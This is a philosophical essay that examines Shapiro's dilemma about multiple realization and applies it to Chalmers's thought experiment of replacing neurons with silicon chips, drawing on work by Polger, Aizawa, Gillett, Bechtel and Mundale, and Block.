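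Polger, citing Shapiro, also says that critics would need physical states that differ too much for any neurological law to unify them but are similar enough to count as the same kind of sensation. Most of the familiar examples don't clearly meet both requirements. People sometimes recover an ability after brain damage because other tissue takes over, but the old and new tissue may be variants of one more general neural kind. Without actual cases, he writes, "it's not clear what non-question-begging reasons one would have" to expect that the laws of nature allow the required variation.

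Polger's complaint is about missing support, and he doesn't say that a conscious silicon brain is a contradiction. The complaint doesn't apply to all of Chalmers's argument, because Chalmers does offer the reason that conscious, rational beings are not massively wrong about their own experience. If this reason is good, it supports one half of Polger's double requirement, that the person with the chips has the same sensations as before. It doesn't support the other half, that the chips differ from neurons in the relevant physical kind. For that, Chalmers relies on the chips containing silicon and working differently inside, but Shapiro's corkscrews show that a difference in material, at least, need not be a difference in kind.

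### The dilemma as a numbered argument

*Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?* doesn't mention silicon neurons, so the argument below is a reconstruction. It applies Shapiro's dilemma to Chalmers's chip in support of Polger's complaint.

1. Suppose that a silicon chip replaces a neuron and preserves its function.
2. Either the chip has all the neuron's causal powers, or it lacks at least one of them.
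3. Causal powers fix physical types, so anything that has all the neuron's causal powers belongs to the neuron's physical type.
4. So if the chip has all the neuron's causal powers, it belongs to the neuron's physical type. (This is the first horn.)
5. Anything that lacks one of the neuron's causal powers does not preserve its function.
6. So if the chip lacks one of the neuron's causal powers, it does not preserve its function, contrary to step 1. (This is the second horn.)
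7. So any chip that preserves the neuron's function belongs to its physical type.

The argument is valid, and step 2 cannot be false. If steps 3 and 5 are also true, no chip could do what a neuron does but differ from it in type, and the replacement story could never provide a counterexample to the identity theory. The short form of the dilemma, that the chip either can do everything the neuron can or has not preserved the neuron's function, leaves steps 3 and 5 unstated.

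Many philosophers would accept something like step 3. Even Aizawa and Gillett, who defend multiple realization, assume that a property is the property it is because of the powers it gives the things that have it. One alternative is to classify things by what they are made of, as chemists do when they say that water is H2O. On that view, a silicon chip with every power of a neuron would still not be a neuron, and the identity theorist could no longer take the first horn of the dilemma.

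But a silicon chip probably couldn't have every causal power of a neuron. Silicon and living tissue react differently to acids, enzymes and heat, and each of those reactions is a causal power. If all of them count, the first horn describes something that couldn't exist. The dilemma then amounts to the claim that no silicon chip preserves a neuron's function, and it depends entirely on step 5.

Step 5 is hard to believe, and Shapiro's own example counts against it. A magnet attracts a steel corkscrew but not an aluminium one, so the aluminium one lacks a causal power, yet it pulls corks just as well. Shapiro claimed only that differences in the *relevant* powers matter.

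Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, write that causal relations are "hostage to the properties of the physical materials" that enter into them. They add that describing something without its physical details doesn't make the thing itself multiply realizable. Physicists ignore most facts about a ball when they calculate how fast it will roll down a slope, and nobody concludes that the acceleration of balls is multiply realized. These are good reasons to ask which materials could do a neuron's work, and perhaps very few could. But they don't support step 5, because they give no reason to think that a replacement has to keep every power the neuron had.

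Suppose, then, that the identity theorist retreats to a weaker version of step 5, on which a chip fails to preserve the function only if it lacks a *relevant* power. This is hardly controversial, but the argument is no longer valid, because a chip could have all the relevant powers without having all the powers that step 3 requires. A little notation helps to show what is missing. Let N be the set of all the neuron's causal powers. Let F be the powers in N that make up its functional role, and T the powers in N that something must have to belong to its physical type. A chip whose powers form the set C preserves the function if F ⊆ C, and it belongs to the type if T ⊆ C. The conclusion follows if

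T ⊆ F,

that is, if the functional role includes every power that the physical type requires. Step 5 in its original form ensures this by making F the same set as N. Without it, the identity theorist needs some other reason to think that T ⊆ F. A functionalist who wants a counterexample has to name a power that belongs to T but not to F, and then show that something without that power could have the same experience.

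### Three chips and five powers

A hypothetical neuron has just five causal powers. It fires when its input reaches a threshold. It releases transmitter within a millisecond of firing. It releases nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses through the surrounding tissue and can affect cells the neuron isn't directly connected to. It uses glucose, and it has a certain weight. Engineers offer three silicon chips to replace it.

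| Power | Neuron | Chip A | Chip B | Chip C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires at the threshold | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Releases transmitter within a millisecond | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Releases nitric oxide | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Uses glucose | yes | no | no | yes |
| Has the neuron's weight | yes | no | no | yes |

Under the numbered argument, chip C belongs to the neuron's physical type (the first horn), and neither A nor B preserves the neuron's function (the second horn).

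The verdict on A is plausible if the nitric oxide matters to the surrounding cells, and Chalmers could accept it too. If the gas affects what the person does or would do, it is one of the neuron's outputs, chip A fails to reproduce it, and a brain full of such chips would not be a functional isomorph of the original. The two sides disagree only if the gas makes no difference to behaviour. In that case Chalmers would count A as a good replacement, but an identity theorist might suspect that experience still depends on the gas.

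Chip B is a harder case because it does all the signalling that the neuron does. According to step 5, it still fails to preserve the neuron's function, merely because it runs on a battery and weighs too much. But real neurons also differ in weight. If a difference in weight changed the function, no two neurons would have the same function, and a neuron would lose its function whenever it grew. The same strictness would ruin the identity theory itself, because if two people's neurons had to match in every power to belong to one type, no two people could share a type of brain state. An identity theorist therefore has to tolerate some differences. Polger does so explicitly when he identifies sensations with brain processes rather than with the molecular processes inside them.

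Once the theorist tolerates differences in weight and fuel, B moves to the first horn. It now has all the powers that count, and it differs from the neuron only as an aluminium corkscrew differs from a steel one. A functionalist will object that the theorist has applied the same tolerance to two separate questions. Using glucose may be irrelevant to the neuron's signals and still be part of what makes it a living cell. In the notation above, it may belong to T without belonging to F. If it does, and if someone with B chips could have a headache, then B is the counterexample that the functionalist was looking for. (Glucose may not be a pure matter of fuel, either. A neuron that uses it leaves less for its neighbours, and someone might count that as one of its effects on them.)

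Miłkowski, in *Computation and Multiple Realizability*, gives a reason to be equally tolerant about function and about type. He compares two IBM computers, the 709 and the 7090, which shared a logical diagram and ran the same programs. The 709 used valves and was six times slower than the 7090, which used transistors. If speed is part of a computer's function, the two had different functions. If it isn't, Miłkowski thinks the difference between valves and transistors matters no more than whether a corkscrew has four threads or five. Either way, he finds no single function with two realizations. To find one, we would have to describe the function loosely and the hardware in detail, and he says both descriptions should be equally detailed. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale had made the same complaint in 1999 about philosophers who describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely.

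This gives the identity theorist a reason that doesn't depend on any view about silicon or consciousness. Chip B and the neuron do the same thing and are the same sort of thing when described coarsely, but they differ in both respects when described finely. But Weiskopf points out that neuroscientists have their own grounds for sorting mechanisms, such as the cell types and transmitters involved, and he thinks it begs the question to classify two things as physically alike just because they meet the same functional description.

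Polger and Shapiro later proposed a stricter test, which appears in the Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017). Two things are different realizations of a kind only if they meet four conditions:

1. One way of classifying them puts them in the same kind.
2. Another way of classifying them puts them in different kinds.
3. The factors that separate them in the second classification are among those that unite them in the first.
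4. The difference between them is distinct from the ordinary variation among members of the kind.

A digital watch and an analogue watch pass the test because they keep time by different mechanisms, but two analogue watches whose minute hands differ slightly in length fail it.

Chip B's weight and battery fail the third condition, since they contribute nothing to the signals that make it resemble a neuron. However, the table lists what the chips do, not how they do it. A neuron fires because ions cross its membrane, and a chip fires because of what happens in its circuits. Those mechanisms enable each of them to fire at the threshold, and they differ far more than one neuron differs from another. By this test, B seems more like the digital watch than the aluminium corkscrew.

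So does C, even though it has all five powers in the table. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, implanted silicon chips might one day realize memory and would be something "that is not neural at all". That description is hard to reconcile with placing chip C in the neuron's physical type. Polger and Shapiro also do not accept the numbered argument's conclusion as a general rule about function and kind. In the summary of another joint paper, they say that multiple realization "is not self-contradictory", only less common than most people suppose.

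An identity theorist could respond by adding the inner workings to the neuron's list of powers. C would then lack some of those powers, so by step 5 it would no longer preserve the neuron's function. That is hard to accept, because every other cell in the brain would receive exactly what it received before. Aizawa and Gillett think the dilemma goes wrong here, because they hold that parts with quite different powers can together give two wholes the same power.

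## If the chip shares the neuron's physical type: what follows for each side

On the first horn, a chip with all the neuron's powers, such as chip C, belongs to the neuron's physical type. But a chip consists mainly of silicon and metal, and a neuron consists mainly of water, fats and proteins. The theorist has to say what type the two could share. (A headache is presumably a process in many neurons, not in one. But if that process consists of activity in components of a certain type, Robot can undergo it only if chips belong to the type.)

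### Candidates for a shared type

Atomic composition is a poor way to define the neuron's physical type. If the type requires an exact arrangement of atoms, no two neurons share it. If it requires only roughly the same proportion of each element, liver cells probably share it too, yet nobody thinks livers feel pain.

An electrochemical type fits neurons better. A neuron fires when ions, which are charged atoms, rush through membrane channels that open and close with the voltage. An ordinary chip works by moving electrons through a solid, so it doesn't belong to this type, but some unusual devices might. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, a paper on brain-inspired hardware, describes proposed chips that compute with differences in ion concentration. It also describes an organic device connected to living cells that release dopamine, which changes the strength of the connection. But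 these devices would belong because their chemistry resembles a neuron's, and Chalmers's chips have no such chemistry inside them.

The theorist could also choose a neurobiological type, the kind neuroscientists use to classify cells and brain areas, but it is unclear whether a chip could ever belong to one. The last candidate is a physical type that leaves out most of the biology, such as storing electric charge and discharging when the voltage crosses a threshold. This type covers both neurons and some silicon circuits, and it is still physical because charge and voltage are physical quantities. In 1991 Mahowald and Douglas built an analog circuit that responds to an injected current with the same pattern of spikes as a cortical neuron, though on a voltage scale about ten times larger.

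Polger and Shapiro distinguish two senses of "abstract." Some things are abstract because they are mathematical objects, such as a Turing machine with its infinite memory. Others are ordinary physical things described without all their details. The charge-and-threshold type is abstract only in the second sense.

The table compares the candidates with a purely functional kind, whose members only need to play the neuron's role. The last column covers one of Cuda's homunculi, who does a neuron's work by radio.

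| What the type requires | Another person's neuron | Analog silicon chip | Homunculus with a radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same arrangement of atoms | no | no | no |
| Firing by the movement of ions | yes | no | no |
| Membership of a neurobiological kind | yes | disputed | no |
| Storing charge and discharging at a threshold | yes | yes | no |
| Playing the neuron's role, by any means | yes | yes | yes |

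An identity theorist on the first horn needs a type that includes the chip, and so must choose between a broad neurobiological type and the charge-and-threshold type. Both are rather coarse, and a critic may suspect that the theorist made them coarse just to include the chip.

### Matching the grain

Bechtel and Mundale's 1999 complaint about mismatched grain gives the identity theorist a principled reason to use coarse physical types. They had already set out the argument in a 1997 conference paper, *Multiple Realizability Revisited*. They noticed that when Putnam said humans and octopuses can both be hungry, he ignored large differences between the two kinds of hunger, such as what the animals want to eat and how they look for it, but counted every difference between their brains. If you describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely, it is easy to find one mental state with many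 realizers. If you describe both coarsely, people and octopuses share a mental state and may also share a kind of brain state. If you describe both finely, they probably share neither.

Bechtel and Mundale took their coarse brain states from neuroscientists, who, they pointed out, had been classifying brains coarsely and across species for a century. Korbinian Brodmann, whose map of the human cortex is still in use, studied 55 species of mammal and gave the same number to what he took to be the same area in each. Researchers who later divided the macaque's visual cortex into 32 areas used three criteria: the types and layers of cells, the connections between areas, and the orderly way the visual field projects onto each area. Connections helped distinguish nearly all of the areas, but cell types and layers distinguished only a minority.

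If surgeons put each chip where its neuron used to be and connected it to the same neighbours, they would preserve the connections and the projection of the visual field. By those criteria, an area of Robot's brain could still count as visual cortex, although a stain for nerve cells would show nothing. This gives the identity theorist only weak support. Neuroscientists use the criteria to tell one area of a brain from another, already assuming that they are looking at a brain. Bechtel and Mundale also limit their main claim to organic life. The argument would fail for the version in which nanobots pass messages to a simulation elsewhere, because the visual field would no longer project onto anything in the head.

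The demand for equal grain also works less well against Chalmers than against Putnam. Putnam compared two animals whose hunger plainly differs in detail. If Chalmers is right, your silicon isomorph's experiences match yours down to the particular shade of red. A fine description of you both would then reveal many differences between your brains but none between your experiences, so the comparison doesn't mix a coarse description with a fine one. Bechtel and Mundale say that when different brain activity seems to produce the same mental state, people have usually not described the mental state finely enough. They may be right about octopuses, but a theorist who says that Robot's experience *must* differ slightly from yours because chips differ from neurons is assuming the identity theory.

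It's also unclear what equal grain means when comparing a headache with a circuit, since the two have no common scale. Bechtel and Mundale say the right grain depends on the purpose of the comparison. This is sensible advice for mapping the cortex, but whether Robot has a headache doesn't depend on why anyone is asking.

### A conscious silicon brain that refutes nobody

Polger allows for broad types differently, by recommending that identity theorists accept what he calls variability, the thesis that "sensation processes are multiply constituted". He thinks this is harmless, as with the tissue that takes over after brain damage, as long as the variants fall under a more general neurobiological kind.

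Polger does not extend this to silicon. But if an identity theorist does, the consequence is simple:

1. A headache is the physical process P.
2. Robot's chips belong to the type of component that P requires, and they are active in the right way, so P is going on in Robot.
3. So Robot has a headache.

Robot was supposed to be a case of a headache without P, but on these assumptions P is present, so the identity theory survives. The theorist can agree with Chalmers that the patient's experience wouldn't fade during the operation, and can explain why. On the identity theory, replacing neurons with chips would be like the ordinary turnover of molecules in a living brain, which doesn't make headaches fade either.

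So the argument's conclusion about Robot can be true without refuting the identity theory. This matters little for Chalmers, since he meant some physicalists to be able to accept his conclusion. It is a problem for role functionalists who hoped to use his story as a counterexample to the identity theory, because they would need an isomorph that lacks P.

The identity theorist also gives up some of the theory's appeal. Many people find it attractive because it seems to explain why a brain feels pain and a computer does not. A theorist who counts chips among the components of P can no longer say that a machine feels nothing because it isn't alive or has no neurons. The theorist might have another reason to deny that a particular machine is conscious, but its being made of silicon would not be enough.

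### Is the broad type a functional kind under another name?

Functionalists will object that if a type is broad enough to include both neurons and chips, its members have nothing in common except what they do. If the identity theorist says that pain is whatever process plays a certain role, in cells or in chips, that is functionalism. Weiskopf complains that calling two things physically alike merely because they meet the same functional description begs the question, and his complaint applies here too.

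William Lycan went further in 1981, writing that "'neuron' can be as much a functional description as 'pain'" (quoted in Cao 2022, *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*). When we call something a neuron, we are already saying something about its job. Johnson (2009), in *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities*, explains the view behind the remark. Lycan thought of nature as a series of levels, with organisms above cells and cells above molecules. At each level, you can describe a thing by its purpose or by its parts, and each part has a purpose and parts of its own. In Lycan's made-up example, a device that recognizes faces contains a scanner, which contains a light meter, which contains chemicals that react to light. Nothing in the series is only function or only structure. The light meter is part of the scanner's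 structure, but it also has a function, which the chemicals carry out.

If Lycan is right, an identity theorist looks like a functionalist who has chosen a rather low level of description. Lycan thought this choice implausible because he doubted that mental states correspond to anything as specific as neuroanatomy.

Someone could resist by denying that biology contains functional kinds. According to *The Churchlands' Neuron Doctrine*, the philosophers Gold and Stoljar hold that even the notion of a reflex is too theoretical to belong to physiology alone. But this would not help an identity theorist who wants broad neurobiological types, since Bechtel and Mundale show that neuroscientists use function to identify brain areas.

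A better reply distinguishes how we pick something out from what it is. Johnson, who rejects Lycan's picture, observes that a carrier of hereditary information is a segment of DNA described by what it does, not a further thing made of DNA. Likewise, "neuron" might be a functional description of something whose nature is physical. But as Rosenberg noted, retroviruses carry their hereditary information in RNA. So each particular carrier may be identical to some molecule, but the general kind *carrier of hereditary information* is not identical to DNA. An identity theorist about types needs more than identity between particulars.

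Polger and Shapiro point out that Smart claimed only that sensations are brain processes, and made no claim about what brain processes are or do. If neuroscientists discovered that brain processes are computations, they would have learned something about sensations without showing that sensations are something other than brain processes. Polger and Shapiro admit that this isn't decisive against multiple realization.

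The reply works for human brains, but on the first horn the identity theorist must also count what happens in Robot's chips as the same kind of process. If the only reason for doing so is that the chips do what neurons do, the theorist has conceded the functionalist's point. To avoid this, the theorist must require something more than playing the neuron's functional role. The two views then differ if something could play that role without belonging to the physical type.

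The homunculi play the neurons' role, but they don't pass on signals by storing charge and discharging it at a threshold, so the charge-and-threshold type excludes them. An identity theorist who chooses this type disagrees with the functionalist about a brain full of homunculi, so the identity theory remains distinct from functionalism. But Chalmers also runs his argument with homunculi. The theorist can't take the first horn in that version, and has to say either that homunculi fail to preserve the neurons' function or that the patient's experience would change. Widening the type again to include the homunculi would leave only the functional kind in the bottom row of the table.

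Even then, one could insist that the two views differ. Every closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, and vice versa, yet having three sides may not be the same property as having three angles. Similarly, Cao, who defends a functionalism without multiple realizability, allows that functionalists and identity theorists might agree about which systems have minds, but for different reasons. Their disagreement would then be about what pain is, and no story about replacing neurons with chips could settle it.

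### Duplicating a neuron relative to a model

*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* offers a more exact way to say when a chip and a neuron are physically alike. On its account, a duplicate needs only the relevant causal powers of the original, and scientists specify which powers are relevant when they build a model. A duplicate doesn't need all the original's causal powers, since a duplicate of a Chinese speaker's brain would then need all the speaker's memories. Nor does it have to belong to the same natural kind, since an artificial heart duplicates a heart without being one by nature.

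On this account, a model consists of some mathematics, an interpretation that specifies which measurable properties the variables stand for, and an interpretation that specifies which causal processes change those properties. A system *simulates* a target if its measurable properties map onto the states of the mathematics. It *duplicates* the target, relative to the model, if its properties have the same structure as the mathematics, are the properties the model specifies, and change by the processes the model specifies.

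The author illustrates this with a grid model of forest fires. Each square is empty, holds a tree or holds a burning tree, and fire spreads to neighbouring trees. A laptop running the model only simulates a fire, because nothing in it burns. If students light and remove candles on a chessboard according to the rules, the flames are real, but they spread because the students light each candle, not because heat ignites it. If the students set out matches close enough to ignite one another and light one in the middle, they duplicate a forest fire relative to the model.

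The brain model that the author chooses, published by Izhikevich and Edelman in 2008, has a million neurons and half a billion synapses. For each neuron, one of its equations is

C·dv/dt = k(v − vᵣ)(v − vₜ) − u + I,

where v is the voltage across the membrane, C the capacitance (how much charge the membrane stores per volt), I the incoming current, and u the effect of the currents through voltage-sensitive channels. The constants vᵣ and vₜ are the resting and threshold voltages, and k sets the scale. The author interprets the equation in terms of ion channels, and derives six conditions for duplicating a brain relative to the whole model. Among other things, a duplicate must have spiking components that work by ion transport, and synapses that depend on dopamine and enzymes. Separate devices already seem to meet most of these conditions, but no existing computer comes close to meeting all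 of them. An ordinary silicon circuit fails the condition about ions, however well its voltage follows the equation.

Models of computation are more permissive, because they leave open which physical quantities their variables stand for. In a simple artificial neural network, each unit adds up its inputs, multiplied by the strengths of the connections, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The author argues that chips with memristors, components whose resistance changes with the current that has passed through them, could duplicate small networks of this kind. The strength of a connection is then an actual resistance, which doubles when the strength doubles. But a machine made of wooden levers, strings and pulleys also duplicates a very simple network. The identity theorist therefore has to be careful, because a type that includes the memristor chip only because it fits the model of computation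 also includes the lever machine.

The charge-and-threshold type lies between these models. It keeps v as a voltage but counts any flow of charge with the right dependence on voltage as the process. A suitable silicon circuit could then duplicate a neuron, but the levers could not. This model is consistent with the author's account, so the identity theorist can state a physical type that includes some chips without including everything that plays the role.

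It would not include Chalmers's chips, though, because they are digital inside. A digital computer typically stores a number as a pattern of 32 charged and uncharged capacitors, so when the number rises by half, no voltage rises by half. The author therefore holds that a digital computer only simulates a neural network, even by the permissive standard for computations. An identity theorist who adopted this account could accept that an analog chip preserves the patient's headache, but would not have the same reason to accept that a digital chip with the same inputs and outputs does.

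The author considers and rejects two ways in which the digital chip might share the neuron's physical type. The first is that the pattern of capacitors has the higher-level property of representing 0.93, just as a gas made of moving molecules has a temperature. The author replies that temperatures have a natural order from colder to hotter, while the pattern represents 0.93 only under a coding convention and would represent something else under another. The second is that the computer contains virtual neurons with virtual voltages. But even Chalmers, who thinks that virtual objects are real, concedes that virtual properties are not the physical properties they mirror. The author adds that the same calculation could simulate burning trees or infected patients, so it doesn't determine which virtual objects exist.

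Three other objections concern the reliance on models. The first is that no two natural systems match exactly, and the author answers that a model comes with a margin of error. The second is that Germany would duplicate Portugal because a fire in each fits the forest-fire model. The author answers that the model represents the fires and supports no conclusions about the countries. The third, which matters most for the identity theorist, is that duplication shouldn't depend on a model at all. The author replies that it plainly does for hearts. A heart of metal and ceramics duplicates a human heart relative to a model of blood flow, and a heart printed from human cells that can't pump blood duplicates it relative to an anatomical model.

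A surgeon knows which of these hearts to use because the patient needs blood to circulate, but nobody has a comparable way to choose between models of a headache. If the right model includes only charge and voltage, some silicon brains could have headaches even if the identity theory is true. If it includes ions, the silicon chip lacks a power that matters, and the identity theorist has to explain why that power should matter to experience when its absence doesn't change the patient's behavior.

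## A chip with the same role but different powers: replies since 2009

Chip B, from the table of three chips, does all the neuron's signalling but runs on a battery and has the wrong weight. According to the numbered argument, it therefore doesn't preserve the neuron's function. It is more natural to say that it lacks two of the neuron's powers but still does the neuron's job. If a chip can fit that description, the dilemma leaves out the case that Chalmers's story is about.

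The omitted case doesn't necessarily support functionalism. Kenneth Aizawa and Carl Gillett use cases like it to defend multiple realization, but Ned Block thinks a chip might do everything the neuron's role requires and still not support experience, because experience might depend on the powers the chip lacks.

### Proteins and potassium

Aizawa and Gillett explain what they mean by realization with the example of channels in a neuron's membrane that let potassium ions through quickly and block other ions. Each channel consists of several large protein molecules. When the electric charge nearby changes, the proteins shift relative to one another and together form a gate that suits potassium. No protein has the channel's power by itself, but the powers of the proteins together result in it.

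They call this the "dimensioned" view. Roughly, properties F₁, …, Fₙ realize a property G in a thing s, under given background conditions, if together they contribute powers to s or to its parts, and s has the powers that make something a case of G because of these contributions. The dependence doesn't run the other way. The channel is open as soon as the proteins are in position, not a moment later, so the relation isn't cause and effect.

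Aizawa (2022), in *The multiple realization of human color vision revisited*, gives a simpler example of how parts with different powers can produce exactly the same property. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms differ in how strongly they attract electrons, but a molecule of two hydrogen atoms and a molecule of two oxygen atoms both have a balanced charge, because the two atoms in each molecule pull equally hard on their shared electrons.

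Similarly, chip B's transistors have none of the powers of potassium channels, and none of them fires at the neuron's threshold, but together they give the chip the power to do so. Neurons are in turn parts of a brain. If a brain has a headache because of what its neurons contribute, chips might contribute different powers that together produce a headache too.

Whether the patient still has a headache depends on which powers something must have to be a headache. A functionalist will cite the powers to distract the patient and make him reach for an aspirin. An identity theorist will say that a headache has every power of a process in neurons, including chemical powers that a silicon brain lacks. The dimensioned view makes sense of the omitted case, but it doesn't tell us which of them is right, so it doesn't show that the patient still has a headache.

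Aizawa and Gillett set aside thought experiments like Putnam's and defend only the claim that, among human beings, different neural properties often realize the same psychological property. Much of their evidence comes from the visual cortex of animals, where the detailed layout of cells differs between individuals. They admit that nobody has yet traced such differences all the way to the powers of a particular psychological property.

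### The charge of begging the question, turned round

Aizawa and Gillett accuse the critics of multiple realization of begging the question themselves. Their main target is Kim, who inferred that if the realizers of a mental state differ in their powers, its instances must too. They argue that he needs a further premise, which they call the "flat" view of realization. This view holds that a realizer and the property it realizes belong to the same individual, and that all the powers of the realized property are among the powers of the realizer.

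Kim's opponents don't accept that premise, and Aizawa and Gillett say Kim gave them no reason to change their minds. Aizawa and Gillett therefore call his argument "at least question-begging" and say Shapiro's has the same fault. They also think the flat view is false, since the proteins realize the channel's power without having it.

The charge seems fair to Kim's argument as they reconstruct it, but less clearly fair to Shapiro. His complaint about dull laws may be mistaken, as Weiskopf's example of lateral inhibition suggests, but his opponents can assess it without first accepting the flat view.

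### Differences that cancel out

Aizawa later pointed out an especially clean way for different parts to produce the same whole. When two properties jointly determine a third, a change in one can make up for a change in the other. The electrical resistance of a wire is an example. It is

R = ρL/A,

where L is the wire's length, A the area of its cross-section, and ρ the resistivity of the metal. Aluminium has about 1.6 times the resistivity of copper, so an aluminium wire with 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper wire of equal length has the same resistance. Something similar happens in nerves. The speed of a signal along an axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's output, depends on the fibre's diameter, the electrical properties of its membrane and the resistance of the fluid inside. Two axons can differ in several of these and still carry signals at the same speed.

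Engineers could use the same trick in a replacement chip. Suppose a neuron takes 0.5 milliseconds to respond to its input and another 0.4 to release its transmitter. A chip might respond in 0.1 milliseconds and take 0.8 to release the transmitter. Neighbouring neurons would receive the transmitter after 0.9 milliseconds in either case.

These examples make it hard to extend Bechtel and Mundale's complaint about mismatched grain to every case of multiple realization. The copper and aluminium wires have the same resistance however finely one measures it, even though the metals are different.

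Critics may doubt that anything like this happens with mental states, which don't seem to be quantities. Aizawa replies that some psychological properties plainly are, such as how fine a detail someone can see or how far their eyes have adapted to the dark. He grants that a critic could accept the physical examples and still think psychological ones unlikely in practice. That objection would help Shapiro, whose doubts concern what is likely, but it would do little to answer Chalmers, who needs only a case that the laws of nature allow.

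Aizawa and Gillett's most detailed psychological example is colour vision. The pigment in the eye's red-sensitive cells comes in two common versions, which differ at amino acid 180 and respond most strongly to slightly different wavelengths. People with either version can pass the usual colour-blindness test, in which they read numerals made of coloured dots. But a more sensitive test, in which they match mixtures of coloured light, reveals differences between the two groups. Strappini and colleagues objected in 2020 that even a slight difference in perception would show that the two groups don't have the same property.

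Aizawa replies that they do share the property that the ordinary test detects, and adds an example that doesn't depend on this point. Transducin is a protein that passes the signal on after a pigment molecule absorbs light. Differences in transducin therefore don't affect which wavelengths the eye responds to, so two people could have different transducin and make exactly the same colour discriminations. This is plausible, although Aizawa infers it from transducin's place in the sequence and from known mutations, not from tests on people who have them. The example also concerns what people can tell apart, so an identity theorist can accept it and still ask whether red *looks* the same to both people.

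### The identity theorists' answer

Polger and Shapiro (2008), in *Understanding the Dimensions of Realization*, had already criticized the dimensioned view in Gillett's earlier work, and they accused him in turn of begging the question. Gillett argued that the flat view must be wrong because it doesn't count the bonding of carbon atoms as a realizer of a diamond's hardness. But defenders of the flat view never considered the atoms candidates, because they think a realizer has to do the job itself, and single carbon atoms aren't hard. Gillett therefore assumed that the flat view is false when he assumed that the atoms realize the hardness.

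Polger and Shapiro would say that the atoms *compose* the diamond. Everyone agrees that the properties of a whole depend on the properties of its parts, but Polger and Shapiro think they do so in many different ways. Grains of sand contribute to a pile differently from how a lever and a screw contribute to a corkscrew. Calling all of these relations realization, they argue, only repeats that wholes depend on their parts.

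They also derive a contradiction from Gillett's account, which holds that only particular instances of properties are realized, such as the hardness of this diamond. An instance occurs only once, so it can't be realized in several ways, yet Gillett says that some realized things are multiply realized. This looks like a problem of wording. On Aizawa's definition, a general property is multiply realized if different sets of properties realize different instances of it, so no single instance has to occur twice.

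Much of the rest seems to be a dispute about who may use the word "realization". Polger and Shapiro have a good claim to it, since philosophers first used it for whatever plays a functional role. But conceding the word to them doesn't restore the second horn of the dilemma. They quote Sydney Shoemaker, a defender of the flat view, who holds that one property realizes another if and only if the powers conferred by the realized property are a *subset* of those conferred by the realizer. A realizer can therefore confer extra powers. In the earlier notation, the chip needs only F ⊆ C, and chip B meets that condition. So the omitted case is possible on both the flat view and the dimensioned one.

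A better answer for identity theorists is that differences inside a neuron may not matter for a headache. Polger argues in *Two Confusions Concerning Multiple Realization* that Gillett wrongly treats multiple realization as absolute and transitive. Transitivity means that if a property has different realizers, so does anything that property helps to realize. Two corkscrews can have levers that are rigid because of different atomic structures without being different kinds of corkscrew. Likewise, two components can fire because of different internal mechanisms without giving rise to different kinds of headache.

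Aizawa partly agrees. He rejects Polger and Shapiro's 2016 charge that, on his view, any variation is enough for multiple realization. The two red pigments also differ in polarity, but he doesn't count that difference because it contributes nothing to colour vision. He and Gillett also tie each claim of multiple realization to a particular level, so a difference among potassium atoms would not by itself show variation at the level of neurons.

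An identity theorist who gives this answer about chip B returns to the first horn of the dilemma, where the patient's headache could continue without refuting the theory. A theorist who thinks the chip's insides matter needs a different answer.

### Computing and being replaceable

The omitted case seems obvious to many people because they are thinking of computers. The same word processor runs on very different hardware, so if the brain is a computer, it is easy to suppose that the mind could run on silicon. In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, Polger and Shapiro suggest that this is an important reason most philosophers still accept multiple realization after fifty years of objections.

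They treat computational functionalism, the view that mental states are computational states, as the best hope for multiple realization. A computational account of pain describes its inputs and outputs in the most general terms. If we explained pain by what it evolved to do, we would soon have to mention the bodies of the animals in which it evolved.

But they doubt that brains compute in the sense the argument needs. One can describe digestion as a function from undigested food to digested food, but nobody concludes that the stomach is a computer. Neuroscientists often talk about computation, but many use the word for whatever internal processes explain cognition. Having a useful computational model of an organ also doesn't make the organ a computer.

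Polger and Shapiro argue that even if brains compute, it doesn't follow that what they compute is multiply realizable. Their point about balls rolling down a slope applies here too, since leaving the physical details out of a description doesn't show that something with other details could fit it. There is better evidence that word processors are multiply realizable, because engineers have built different machines that run them, whereas nobody has yet produced a headache in anything but a brain.

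This is a good objection to the short argument that brains compute, computers can be silicon, and so silicon brains can have minds. It is less effective against Chalmers, who relies on the strangeness of the half-replaced patient rather than on an analogy with word processors. Polger and Shapiro can still ask whether the chips in his story are possible, but the answer depends on facts about neurons and silicon, not on their doubts about the word "computation".

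### Block and what lies beneath the computation

Block argues that even if the chip is possible and the brain does compute, this would not settle whether the patient is conscious. His paper *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* circulated in 2025 and appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post about the paper, Block argues that many theories of consciousness neglect a serious possibility, that the "subcomputational" biological processes underlying the brain's computations are themselves necessary for consciousness.

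Block explained the idea in a January 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll. Electronic circuits can add numbers, and so can gears and pulleys. They do the same computation, but that leaves open whether the computations that go with consciousness need a particular kind of realizer.

Block says we don't know whether consciousness is more like freezing or more like reasoning. A system could carry out the computations that describe a liquid turning into a crystal without anything in it freezing. But a machine that performs the computations involved in reasoning arguably is reasoning.

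Block thinks that F ⊆ C might hold while T ⊆ C fails. The chip would then have every power in the neuron's role but not every power that experience requires. Identity theorists who agree can accept that the chip preserves the neuron's function and deny only that it preserves the headache. This is a more plausible thing to say about chip B, but it means giving up the second horn. To reject Chalmers's argument, they now have to find fault with one of its premises, and Block does question what the argument assumes about introspection.

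He told Carroll that mechanisms matter, not materials, and that there might be something like a neuron that used different ions, or even "some silicon way of doing it". On his view, whether a silicon device could support experience would depend on whether it worked by the right kind of mechanism, and Chalmers's digital chips would be poor candidates.

Block suggests that the right mechanism might be the mixture of electrical and chemical signalling in animal brains, where signals travel electrically within a neuron and mostly chemically between neurons. He mentions that chemical synapses let neurons inhibit one another, but admits that some electrical synapses do this too. He also mentions learning, and the possibility that early comb jellies had purely electrical nervous systems and never gave rise to more complex animals. He presents all this as speculation.

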